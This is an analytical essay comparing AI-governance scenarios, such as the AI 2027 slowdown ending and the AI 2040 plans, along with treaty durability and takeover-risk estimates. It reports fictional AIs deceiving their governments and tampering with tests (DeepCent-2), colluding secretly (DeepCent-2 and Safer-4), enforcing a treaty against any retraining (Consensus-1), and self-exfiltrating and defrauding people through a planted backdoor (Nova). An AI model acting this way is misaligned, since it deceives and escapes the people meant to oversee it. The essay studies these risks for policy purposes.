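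At a summit in June, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 probably can't be trusted and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by Safer-4, using older Chinese models, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have tampered with the tests, since it has been running security in China's data centres, but the talks make no further progress.

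In July DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without telling its government. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants to spend the rest of time on research, using resources from space. The two AIs divide these resources according to power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 leaves Earth almost entirely to Safer-4, and in return for a few per cent more of the resources, it will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

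The AIs also draft a peace treaty for the two governments to sign. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI. Its first duty is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives, and it also enforces the AIs' private deal. The inspectors needn't find every old chip, because once the new ones are a large majority in both countries, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat much of its own computing infrastructure. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments sign, and people in both countries celebrate.

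American officials can't confirm Safer-4's account of this conversation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that DeepCent-2 might confess through hints in public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. Safer-4 is honest in the story, but a misaligned Safer-4 could have given Washington the same false reassurance that DeepCent-2 gave Beijing.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. Drones support a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections. The superintelligences have been planning this for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and governments join a federal world government with "United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control".

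### Which Americans win

The United States controls the world government, but a committee of ten to twenty people controls America's AI. American voters have little say over the committee and don't know everything it does. In May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. In that year's election, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily. The committee still gives both candidates the same access to superhuman advice, partly because some members believe in a fair election and partly because others fear being exposed.

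Life improves for nearly everyone. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries, and new medicines arrive every week. Wealth becomes much more unequal because people who held the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly pursues real crime. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most people to do very well in the long run, compared with what they expected in 2025.

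The AI Futures Project leaves open what the committee does with its power. It thinks the committee could give control to Congress, which might later return it to the public. This is more likely if members quarrel, because the AIs then won't back one side and Congress can exert real influence. The committee could also keep its power, probably indefinitely, perhaps after purging some members. By 2030 the members probably know which will happen, even if nobody else does.

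Kokotajlo and Lifland are blunter in a note to the scenario's other ending. They borrow the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it refers to a generation able to shape all later generations as they please. The conditioners are misaligned AIs in the race ending and, according to the note, the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

Rodriguez and Cox see an irreversible concentration of power here, a description that fits better if the committee keeps power than if it gives way to Congress. If Congress takes over, Americans would regain control of their government. People elsewhere would gain less, because they would live under a world government that answers to an American legislature. Chinese citizens would have elected their own leaders, but those leaders would have limited power over anything the US government cared about.

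The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this ending and says it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It calls the ending its best guess at how people might muddle through, with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". This ending was the harder one to write because the story had to reach a good outcome from a bad start, which may help explain why America wins. By the time the story branches, a Chinese AI is two months behind and its makers are cutting corners, so any hopeful version has to make that AI harmless. Once the president has turned down a compromise, a stronger American AI is the obvious way to do that.

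The AI Futures Project adds that several companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and invites them to write down what they want. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that most companies' real plan is closer to the race ending. They gather from private conversations that most people at the leading companies don't expect to have to slow down at all, because they expect their AIs to be aligned in the first place.

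### Plan C: spending the lead

Plan C of *AI 2040*, in which the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, follows the same route and then joins the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan C therefore includes everything that happens in that ending to the committee, the Chinese government and the rest of the world.

In this plan, slowing down uses up a company's lead. OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead and uses about three months. It recovers only because the president gives it other companies' chips and American hackers hold DeepCent back. If American competitors were a month behind, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Plan C's minimum delay of one month would use up the whole lead. The company would then have to trust its competitors to wait too, or rely on the government to stop them.

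Plan C also assumes that the country behind won't be careful. Every month OpenBrain spends on safety makes the race look winnable to DeepCent, which has no lead time to use for safety itself. American caution doesn't make the Chinese AI any safer. In the slowdown ending, China's failure to align DeepCent-2 even helps the United States, because an AI loyal to Beijing would not have betrayed its government. It would presumably have bargained for the Communist Party's survival and a Chinese share of space, and the United States would have had to either fight or accept something closer to a draw.

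### Plan B: slowing the rival down

In Plan B the United States gets its extra time by slowing China down. The president announces an American-led coalition and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. China and Russia refuse to join. The United States merges its AI work into one body, "The Project", under the president's control. American agents sabotage Chinese AI development, and The Project uses the time for alignment research.

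The slowdown ending gives an idea of how much sabotage might delay a rival. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February 2028. At 40%, a year of work takes twenty months, so the United States would gain eight months if its own work continued at full speed. But Kokotajlo and Lifland note that OpenBrain also has to slow its work to protect itself, though by less than DeepCent does.

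Unlike the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, Plan B works only if the sabotage is one-sided. China would have good reason to attack American data centres in return, and it may have options besides hacking. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider war when they can't get a mutual slowdown and think America is about to build an insurmountable lead. A campaign to keep them from ever catching up would confirm that fear. It would also make a later agreement harder, since Washington would be asking China to accept inspections from the government that had sabotaged its computers.

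Plan B resembles "The New '90s" in that the government controls AI at home and denies it to rivals abroad, but Plan B uses the time this gains for safety work. It may concentrate power even more than the slowdown ending, where executives and officials can at least watch one another. If one president controls The Project and the alignment research succeeds, he would have an obedient superintelligence that would let him stay in office after losing an election. His allies abroad would have helped protect The Project by holding back China, without gaining control over it.

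The AI Futures Project left the outcomes of its alternative plans ambiguous, so Plan B doesn't have to end with the fall of the Chinese government. Washington could in principle use its extra time to align a superintelligence and then offer China generous terms, but China would have no way to insist on them.

### Plan A: nearly a tie, proposed by Washington

Plan A comes much closer to a draw. The Chinese government survives, its companies work under the same rules as American ones, and each country can shut down the other's chips. According to Axios, Plan A is meant to have "multiple companies across multiple countries" approach superintelligence slowly and safely. Forethought fears that China would be more likely to win if the agreement failed and the race started again, a risk that anyone planning for American dominance would be unlikely to accept.

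America still has a special role because, in Astral Codex Ten's account, its president makes the proposal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this is a lot to expect of US leaders, who by 2028 would have to see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem, as AI-safety researchers do. The reader says most politicians see them as completely separate issues.

A leading power has made such an offer before. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points to a present-day campaign named after the Baruch Plan. In that 1946 plan, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. It would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union gave up the chance to build any. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Plan A removes that objection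 by having both countries move their chips into inspected sites over the same period, but China would still have to believe that America wasn't using the deal to protect its lead.

America also gets a larger share of the gains. Plan A reportedly gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and all other countries 45%. America has about 4% of the world's people, so it would get more than eight times what an equal split per person would give it. China, with about 17%, would get slightly more than an equal split, and the other countries, with nearly four-fifths of the world's people, would get less than half of the compute and robots.

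Whether 35 to 20 amounts to a tie depends partly on which side other countries take. If most of the remaining 45% belonged to firm American allies, the balance would be closer to four to one. If those countries acted independently, neither superpower would have a majority, and each would need their support. A lead of less than two to one also matters less under Plan A than in a race, because the agreement forbids either country from using its chips to start an intelligence explosion.

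The United States would still give up a lot under the split. In their earlier scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that America has about 70% of the world's AI compute in late 2027 and that China has about 12% the year before. If the real shares were similar when the deal was signed, the deal would halve America's share and raise China's by two-thirds. American companies would also have to publish their methods. Friedman objects that Plan A avoids the hard bargaining by giving China much of what would make a deal attractive. Shared fear of losing control of AI doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on capability, or how to divide the gains. He also thinks a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

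Friedman's criticism weakens the claim that Plan A is achievable, but it also makes the plan hard to call a disguised American victory, because the United States gives up too much. Supporters of American primacy could more plausibly complain that the president has negotiated badly.

The dividends from the AI economy are more lopsided, with people in other countries reportedly receiving a small fraction of what Americans get. They could still become very rich by today's standards. In a footnote to the scenario, world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. The footnote is quoted by a reader of the announcement because it seems to contain a misprint. Someone who gained a tenth as much would be twenty times as rich. But an average can hide enormous differences, and relative wealth will matter if people use it to buy compute, land or political influence.

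Kokotajlo regards the exact balance of compute as negotiable, which suggests that Plan A could work without a larger American share. The balance only has to keep either country from breaking out and make both prefer the deal to a race. Giving China 30% of the compute and paying equal dividends everywhere might be harder to sell to American voters, but it would serve the plan's purposes at least as well.

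### The six questions

The table applies the six questions about an ending to the slowdown ending and to four plans in *AI 2040*. Plan C shares a column with the slowdown ending because Plan C joins that ending. Plan A's answer about overruling the AI is based on Alexander's account of the handover.

| Question | *AI 2027* slowdown and Plan C | Plan B | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms? | The Oversight Committee, through Safer-4 | The US president, leading a coalition | The US and China together, later with most major countries | The governments that agree to the halt, above all the US and China |
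| Who can enforce them? | Consensus-1, on both countries' chips | The US and its partners, by sabotage | The US and China, against each other | The same governments, through controls on AI development |
| Who can overrule the AI? | The committee can direct Safer-4, but no government can retrain Consensus-1 to drop the treaty | The president, if alignment succeeds | Governments until about 2040; after that, nobody on questions such as nuclear weapons | People, since only existing models remain in use |
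| Which governments survive? | The American one, though perhaps only in form; the Chinese one falls | America's; China's fate is open | Both, along with other members | All of them, as far as AI is concerned |
| How are the gains divided? | Basic income and aid for most, fortunes for investors, most of space for Safer-4's side | Open, but the coalition controls them | Reportedly 35/20/45 for compute and robots, with much larger dividends for Americans | Much smaller gains, from AI that already exists |
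| Can people reverse it? | Not the treaty; the committee might give up its power | Probably not once America has superintelligence | Yes at first, hardly at all after the handover | Yes, governments can resume development |

Plan S looks the most neutral, but if the halt began while American companies had the best models and the most data centres, they would keep that advantage for as long as it lasted. This is especially true of Kokotajlo's version, which lets companies go on building data centres to run existing models. China might see this as an easy American win. The advantage would be limited, however, because nobody could use it to build superintelligence, and Chinese companies could narrow the gap by building more data centres too.

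### How much each ending needs from the United States

Suppose China and the United States swapped roles in the slowdown ending. DeepCent would align its superintelligence, OpenBrain's would secretly betray the United States, and a world government under obvious Chinese control would follow. Humans would still be in charge, which is the condition the AI Futures Project set itself for this ending, so the condition doesn't require an American win even though the plot includes one. Pavel and colleagues, however, would classify the same events as gains for America's adversaries, and Anthropic would consider them a disaster for democracy.

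The slowdown ending still depends on an American victory. People survive on good terms because the side with the aligned AI is more powerful, and in this story only the United States has enough compute to stop for three months and still catch up. If DeepCent-2 had been the stronger AI, it would have taken most of space and had far less reason to leave Earth to Safer-4. Plan C also depends on an American victory.

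Plan B also depends on an American win, at least until alignment is solved, because it fails if China reaches superintelligence first. The outcome after that is less certain, because a victorious coalition could share power with China, but the plan would have left China unable to demand a share.

Plan A would look much the same with the countries reversed. China would make the proposal, Chinese companies would publish their research, and China would perhaps keep the larger share of compute. Neither government would have defeated the other. The proposal needn't come from the leading country. In *AI 2027*, China wants a mutual slowdown, and European governments call for a pause before either superpower offers one. But a country with most of the world's compute can make any such agreement worthless by staying out of it. Plan A needs American leadership in the sense that the US government must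 accept limits while it is still ahead and keep to them through several changes of president.

Plan S doesn't require an American victory or, in principle, American leadership. China or a group of middle powers could propose a halt, and its success wouldn't depend on who was ahead when it started. The United States would still have to sign, though, and be willing to stop while it was ahead.

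## Whether a lead buys safety and whether an agreement would last

Two people can want the same ending and still disagree about whether the United States should try to stay ahead or negotiate. One may expect a lead to greatly improve safety, while the other may expect rivals to keep an agreement for a long time. These are questions of fact, though the evidence on both is thin.

A lead makes superintelligence safer only if it is long enough for the necessary work, the leader spends it on that work, and no rival attacks in the meantime. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time.

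### How much time the lead contains

*How to pace the US frontier* (Kokotajlo et al., AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimates that the American lead in raw capability is about four to eight months. If American companies stopped, it estimates that China would take longer to catch up, about a year, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. They make much of their progress by training on the answers of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

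A one-year lead is about as long as the dangerous period. In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. A country that used its whole lead to slow down during that period would have two and a half years instead.

It also matters when the country uses its lead to slow down. In the timeline for an all-out race that Hamamoto reports from *AI 2040*, AI research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030 and 250 times by late 2030. If safety research sped up equally, a month's delay would allow five months of work at today's speed at the beginning and almost 21 years of it near the end. The AI Futures Project therefore cares most about slowing down late, when AIs can help more with alignment and haste is more dangerous. But a government that waits for the best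 moment may miss it, because it could change its mind or because more dangerous abilities could arrive while it is still debating whether AI has automated coding.

Theft could remove most of America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so China might get superhuman AI right after the United States builds it. If the United States slowed down and urgently improved security, it might be further ahead when AI reaches that level. Someone who cared about beating China but not about misalignment could therefore support a slowdown.

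The leading company also has American competitors. In the story for Plan C, in which that company spends part of its lead on safety, its pause ends once competitors catch up and China closes in. According to Hamamoto, the companies then tell the president they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still "move comfortably faster than China". That may be true, but it bases the safety budget on what the companies can spend while staying ahead of China, which could be much less than alignment requires.

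### Why the odds under Plan C run from 20% to 70%

*AI 2040* calls Plan C bad but better than an all-out race. Among its six authors, Greenblatt puts the risk of misaligned takeover under the plan at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. Hamamoto reports a shared verdict closer to the pessimists' view, that a delay of a few months wouldn't make up for understaffed, hurried safety teams that overrate their own results.

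Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and he gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for thinking a few months won't be enough. A capable AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Engineers normally test a system, see what fails and fix it, but they can't do that with a failure that stays hidden until it is catastrophic. He also expects AI designs to change several times on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs, and thinks researchers will have to stop and redo some of them. Safety features may take time too. An aligned AI may need a longer training run, much as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without.

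The point about hidden failures best explains a 70% risk. If researchers can't tell whether their fixes worked, a few extra months may only make them more confident in a misaligned system. The other reasons concern how long the work takes, and a one-year lead would partly address them.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated takeover risks from 7% under his version of Plan A to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He concluded that people should focus on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies are critical to both. His low figure for Plan C fits this advice, since there would be little point in improving a plan that was almost sure to fail.

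Lifland's estimates suggest that effort matters as well as time. Hamamoto reports that Lifland expects the most dangerous stretch, from automated coding to AI that could take over, to last about a year in an all-out race and 1.1 years under Plan C. Although Plan C adds only about five weeks, Lifland gives it a 40% chance of avoiding takeover, compared with 25% for the race. Adding domestic regulation lengthens the period by nearly five more months but raises the chance by only another five percentage points, so he can't be attributing the improvement to extra time alone. A company willing to give up part of its lead would presumably also take safety more seriously throughout, and part of the disagreement over Plan C may be about how careful such a company would be.

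Others doubt that even a decade would be enough. In a comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people working with AIs on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be to back away from superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, but that people are unlikely to listen. For him, the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

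The AI Futures Project also gives illustrative numbers for a careful use of the lead. If the risk of takeover is 75% at full speed, strict American rules might reduce it to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. With three leading companies, this is an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The project compares that with the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

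On these numbers, delay can also backfire. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for eighteen months have a 58% chance of avoiding a takeover (0.99⁵⁴). If they take thirty months at the same monthly risk, their chance falls to 40% (0.99⁹⁰). To limit the total takeover risk to 40% over thirty months, each company would have to cut its monthly risk to below 0.6%. Extra time therefore helps only if people use it to make each month much safer.

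### American officials faced with a Chinese sprint

Whether a lead provokes an attack depends on what officials do when they expect to fall behind. RAND studied the American side in an exercise called "Two Moonshots", which Predd and colleagues ran six times and described in October 2025. The players had to recommend a course of action to the president. Staff gave them options, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

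The crisis began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the government for direct support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. The players therefore had to judge two technical claims, one from a rival state and one from a company that wanted help.

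Players often called for more investment and looser rules on energy, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would keep its advantage. Their advice on China depended largely on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

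Predd and colleagues found that players' views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Any strategy based on a lead puts Chinese officials in the position these players were in. They would learn that a rival expects to reach AGI first, and would have to decide whether its advantage would last. If some Americans responded by wanting to hold their rival back, some Chinese officials probably would too.

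The exercise can't show how likely that is. Six runs are too few to estimate how often real officials would choose each option, and players in a game don't bear the consequences. Americans' choices also reveal little about how Beijing would respond or whether AGI gives the first country a lasting advantage. The opening probably affects what players choose, too. "Two Moonshots" starts with a Chinese sprint, which draws attention to rivalry, whereas the joint shutdowns in the AI Futures Project's war games usually follow an AI's escape.

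*AI 2040* says an American race through the intelligence explosion could lead to a world war even without sabotage. According to Hamamoto, it argues that China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise what was coming and fear American domination. It also considers the risk of war high under Plan B, in which America sabotages Chinese AI. In its story for that plan, the president has to choose by 2031 between handing control to AIs and escalating towards war. These are expectations, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

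### How long rivals keep agreements

Arms control has a short track record. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points to START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Together they held for a few decades, until the war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.

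Suppose a deal begins in 2029 and has the same chance *p* of surviving each year, whatever happened the year before. Its chance of reaching 2040 is then *p*¹¹, which is 0.57 if *p* is 0.95 and 0.80 if *p* is 0.98. For a 90% chance of reaching 2040, the deal would need about a 99% chance of surviving each year.

Alexander's examples contain two breakdowns in a little over thirty years of treaties, or about 6% a year. At that rate, a deal from 2029 would have roughly an even chance of reaching 2040. But he chose these cases to show that treaties end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea withdrew in 2003. Counting that treaty as a survivor lowers the failure rate to a little over 2% a year and raises the chance of reaching 2040 to nearly 80%. No particular figure is very reliable when including one more treaty changes the estimate this much.

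The risk would also vary from year to year. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 under a president who hadn't negotiated it, and a deal made in 2029 would have to survive at least the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election carried a one-in-five risk of ending it, the deal would have a 64% chance of surviving both, even if nothing went wrong in the other years.

A deal that breaks down early can still be useful. With a 0.95 chance of surviving each year, it would last a little over eight of the eleven years on average. The AI Futures Project thinks American limits alone could gain about a year at most, so even a fragile agreement would probably gain several times as much. Hamamoto explains that under a halt, alignment researchers have only older AIs to work with, so they make less progress before the race resumes. Under Plan A they have much better AIs, but the world also has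 far more compute to race with if the agreement breaks down.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make an agreement last longer. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks its AIs would probably turn on it under current conditions. A president also can't do much with nuclear weapons in domestic politics, but could use superintelligence to become a dictator. Both governments and their citizens would therefore have reasons of their own to keep the limits. Kokotajlo also expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, so they might settle disputes before the deal collapsed.

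Other differences make an AI agreement harder to keep. Better chips and algorithms would make cheating more rewarding every year, while a stored warhead doesn't become more powerful. Kokotajlo's argument about shared danger also works only if leaders believe in the danger, and after a decade without a serious incident, a new president might decide that the limits had never been necessary.

### The same sum for a lead

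A lead can also end in any year through theft, a new method or a rival's larger investment. The table shows the chance that a lead or an agreement lasts for different lengths of time.

| Chance of surviving each year | 1 year | 11 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 57% | 21% | 8% |
| 98% | 98% | 80% | 55% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |

Plan C needs a lead for only a year or so, and on these figures the lead would probably last that long. The greater danger is that the leader fails to align its AI. For American primacy, the greater danger is losing the lead, which has to last indefinitely. If the lead had a 98% chance of surviving each year, it would more likely than not be gone within 35 years.

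Supporters of primacy can reply that the odds wouldn't stay the same, because a country with an aligned superintelligence might be able to stop anyone else from building one, which would make its lead nearly permanent. But whoever controlled the superintelligence would be equally hard to remove. A lead that others could still overturn would be less dangerous in the wrong hands, but also less reliable.

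The table leaves out the chance that the two countries ever sign an agreement. America already has a lead, while *AI 2040* gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. If the chance of signing is 15% and the deal has a 95% chance of surviving each year, the chance that the countries sign it and keep it until 2040 is under 9%. This is a good reason not to expect Plan A, but a weaker reason not to work for it, since its supporters hope to raise the odds of signing.

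### Extending the lead and preparing to slow down

Some people would rather not choose yet between a lead and an agreement. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations that would lengthen the American lead and also prepare the United States to slow AI development together with China. It finds good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore prefers measures that would be worth having even if the danger is small.

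IFP wants to extend the lead to give the government time and leverage. It would tighten controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, help companies stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and set standards for protecting models from theft. It also wants the United States to have enough electricity and sites for new data centres.

To prepare for a slowdown, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with industry to develop ways to check what AI chips are doing. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for the Center. The partnership would coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their help. American officials would use their existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare verification methods.

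IFP would have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The limits would apply only if a company crossed a threshold. Incentives would then steer its chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't could both accept such a rule, because it would have little effect if the explosion never came.

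This approach keeps both options open, but its two halves may undermine each other. China may see tighter chip controls as proof that America wants verification only to preserve its lead. Kokotajlo also thinks the controls have probably made a deal less likely, but his team's September summary for policymakers recommends enforcing the existing ones, according to Hamamoto. The leverage also does nothing for safety until somebody uses it, and an American government might always want a slightly larger lead before making an offer.

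### Limits at home first

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes first. Starting with domestic regulation means the United States can act before any other country agrees. It would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

In August his team set out four tentative options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second is a lasting division of compute, for instance at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.

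Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other AI research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would bear the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But fixed shares gain most of their time while AIs are still fairly weak, when extra time is worth less.

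Under the third option, companies could use an AI model in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow a fast intelligence explosion a great deal and a gradual one much less, so people who doubt that an explosion is coming would have little reason to object. The public would also get to use new models before the companies used them to build the next ones.

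The last option is a limit on risk itself, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors with as much access as employees would estimate each company's risk. The AI Futures Project thinks this would work best if done well, because a company could lower its estimated risk by using safer designs as well as by slowing down. But companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

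The plan keeps the United States in the race with China. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopts similar ones and relax them if China speeds up. The plan therefore begins as domestic regulation and becomes something like Plan A only if China joins. Lifland estimates a 45% chance of avoiding takeover under domestic regulation and 72% under Plan A. If domestic regulation had a one-in-five chance of leading to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding takeover would be about 50%. That is a modest improvement, but officials and auditors would also gain experience that would make a later agreement easier to run.

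### From an open letter to talks between governments

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and IFP later counted over 1,300 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI research, but left open whether governments should do so now.

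According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have suggested that they would support managing the pace. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reports that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

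Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't slow its research, but a slowdown would need evaluators there. Amodei's other two proposals depend on competitors and foreign governments. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, so his support for a common limit is weak evidence that his company would use its own lead for safety.

The US and Chinese governments have started talking too. Axios reported that after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The joint guidelines that IFP proposes would suit such a dialogue. The dialogue suggests that both governments think they have something to discuss, but agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than opening data centres to each other's inspectors.

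On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that, according to estimates he cited, leading companies use around half their compute for AI research. He argued that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race and free compute for customers and safety work. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo also asked for much more transparency and gave about a 50% chance that AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

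### Evidence that would change minds

A period of American restraint would test the estimate that China needs a year to catch up. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones quickly caught up, the lead would be too short to improve safety much, and domestic limits would look much riskier. If Chinese companies slowed down too, the United States would have more room for caution than its politicians usually assume. The theft of a leading model would suggest that racing ahead mostly helps the country behind.

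Greenblatt's 20% estimate for Plan C would look more reasonable if companies that caught an AI deceiving them withdrew the model, found the cause and accepted a delay of months while competitors carried on. A quick fix followed by the next training run would support Kokotajlo's 70%. Published figures on how companies divide their compute, and reports from evaluators working inside them, would help outsiders tell which response a company had chosen.

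The most useful test of an agreement would be an attempt to cheat. Engineers could try to hide a training run in the verifiable data centre that IFP wants, while inspectors tried to find it. If the inspectors repeatedly failed, that would seriously weaken the case for Plan A. The test would be even more informative if Washington let Chinese experts take part. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiations fail in his team's stories for Plans B, C and D because the United States won't let China check its compliance.

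The new dialogue will also provide some evidence about how long agreements last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when Plan A is supposed to begin. If the next president drops the talks because a predecessor started them, it will be hard to believe that a far more demanding deal would have a 98% chance of surviving each year.

Both sides might change their minds if AI research stopped speeding up. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in capability as of August 2026. Automation might only keep progress at its present rate, in which case a lead of a few months would be worth only a few months of ordinary research, and governments would have longer to negotiate. If capabilities began to jump every few weeks, there might be no time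 to build the inspection system Plan A needs, and a government that wanted to slow down would have to start with the crude pause at home.

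## Good futures that neither group portrays

A government choosing between a lead and an agreement is considering only endings that scenario writers have already described. There may be other good endings. One can look for them by listing futures that many people would plausibly welcome, then checking whether scenario writers present each one as good or bad, mention it in passing or leave it out.

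Seven possible good futures are easy to imagine but appear in neither group's scenarios. China could lead in a way that other countries find tolerable, or middle powers could shape the outcome. Countries could share the gains equally. The public could vote on whether to build superintelligence, or could own the AI companies and hold their managers to account. AI could spread slowly and never become superintelligent. The future could also go well for AI systems, if they turn out to have interests of their own.

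It is hard to prove that a future is missing, because writers often put their more unusual ideas in footnotes and supplements. The table below therefore uses "absent" only for two sets of scenarios, one European and one Canadian, that are short enough to check line by line. For the others, it lists the closest ending.

Scenario writers may leave out a future because they think it implausible, because they expect their readers to reject it, or because it never occurred to them. These gaps matter more in a recommendation, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, than in a forecast, because readers of a recommendation may assume that the team rejected whatever it left out.

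### Ten endings from Europe

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the best systems. In the full study, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the team says it chose scenarios that were varied as well as plausible so that policymakers can look for measures that would work in many futures. This is a standard for judging policies, and the team names no ending that it wants, though its titles and tone show which endings it prefers.

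One of those is "A Bright Winter". Developers run out of good training data, and their models keep getting lost in long tasks. In 2027 the fictional leading company, FrontierAI, trains a model with five times as much compute as any earlier public model and gets only a modest improvement. AI stocks crash. But the existing technology keeps getting cheaper, small models run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to their own languages. Doctors learn to check an AI's diagnosis against their own. Talk of an arms race has already faded, because defence analysts no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. By 2029 most people think of AI as one more tool.

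The timing of this scenario already looks wrong. Özcan and colleagues describe progress flattening out by late 2026, with agents still unable to manage long, complicated tasks. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July of that year. A plateau could still come later, or governments could impose one.

"Licensed Utopia" is the more hopeful ending of the scenario about diplomacy. In 2027 a user tells FrontierAI's new agent, Nova, to make quick money by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds a back door it had planted in the company's systems, copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by tricking people online, before the company and the US military shut it down. The public is frightened, and in 2029 the American and Chinese leaders agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both countries keep developing them in private.

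Researchers then find a way to detect deception inside AI models, and use older, trusted models to check newer ones. In 2031 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. Members review the permitted level of capability every year and can raise it only by a supermajority. Licensed companies pay a 25% tax on AI, which the members divide according to population and development needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already inspects nuclear sites, enforces the rules. The world economy eventually grows by 7% a year, very fast by historical standards but much slower than the 85% in Plan A.

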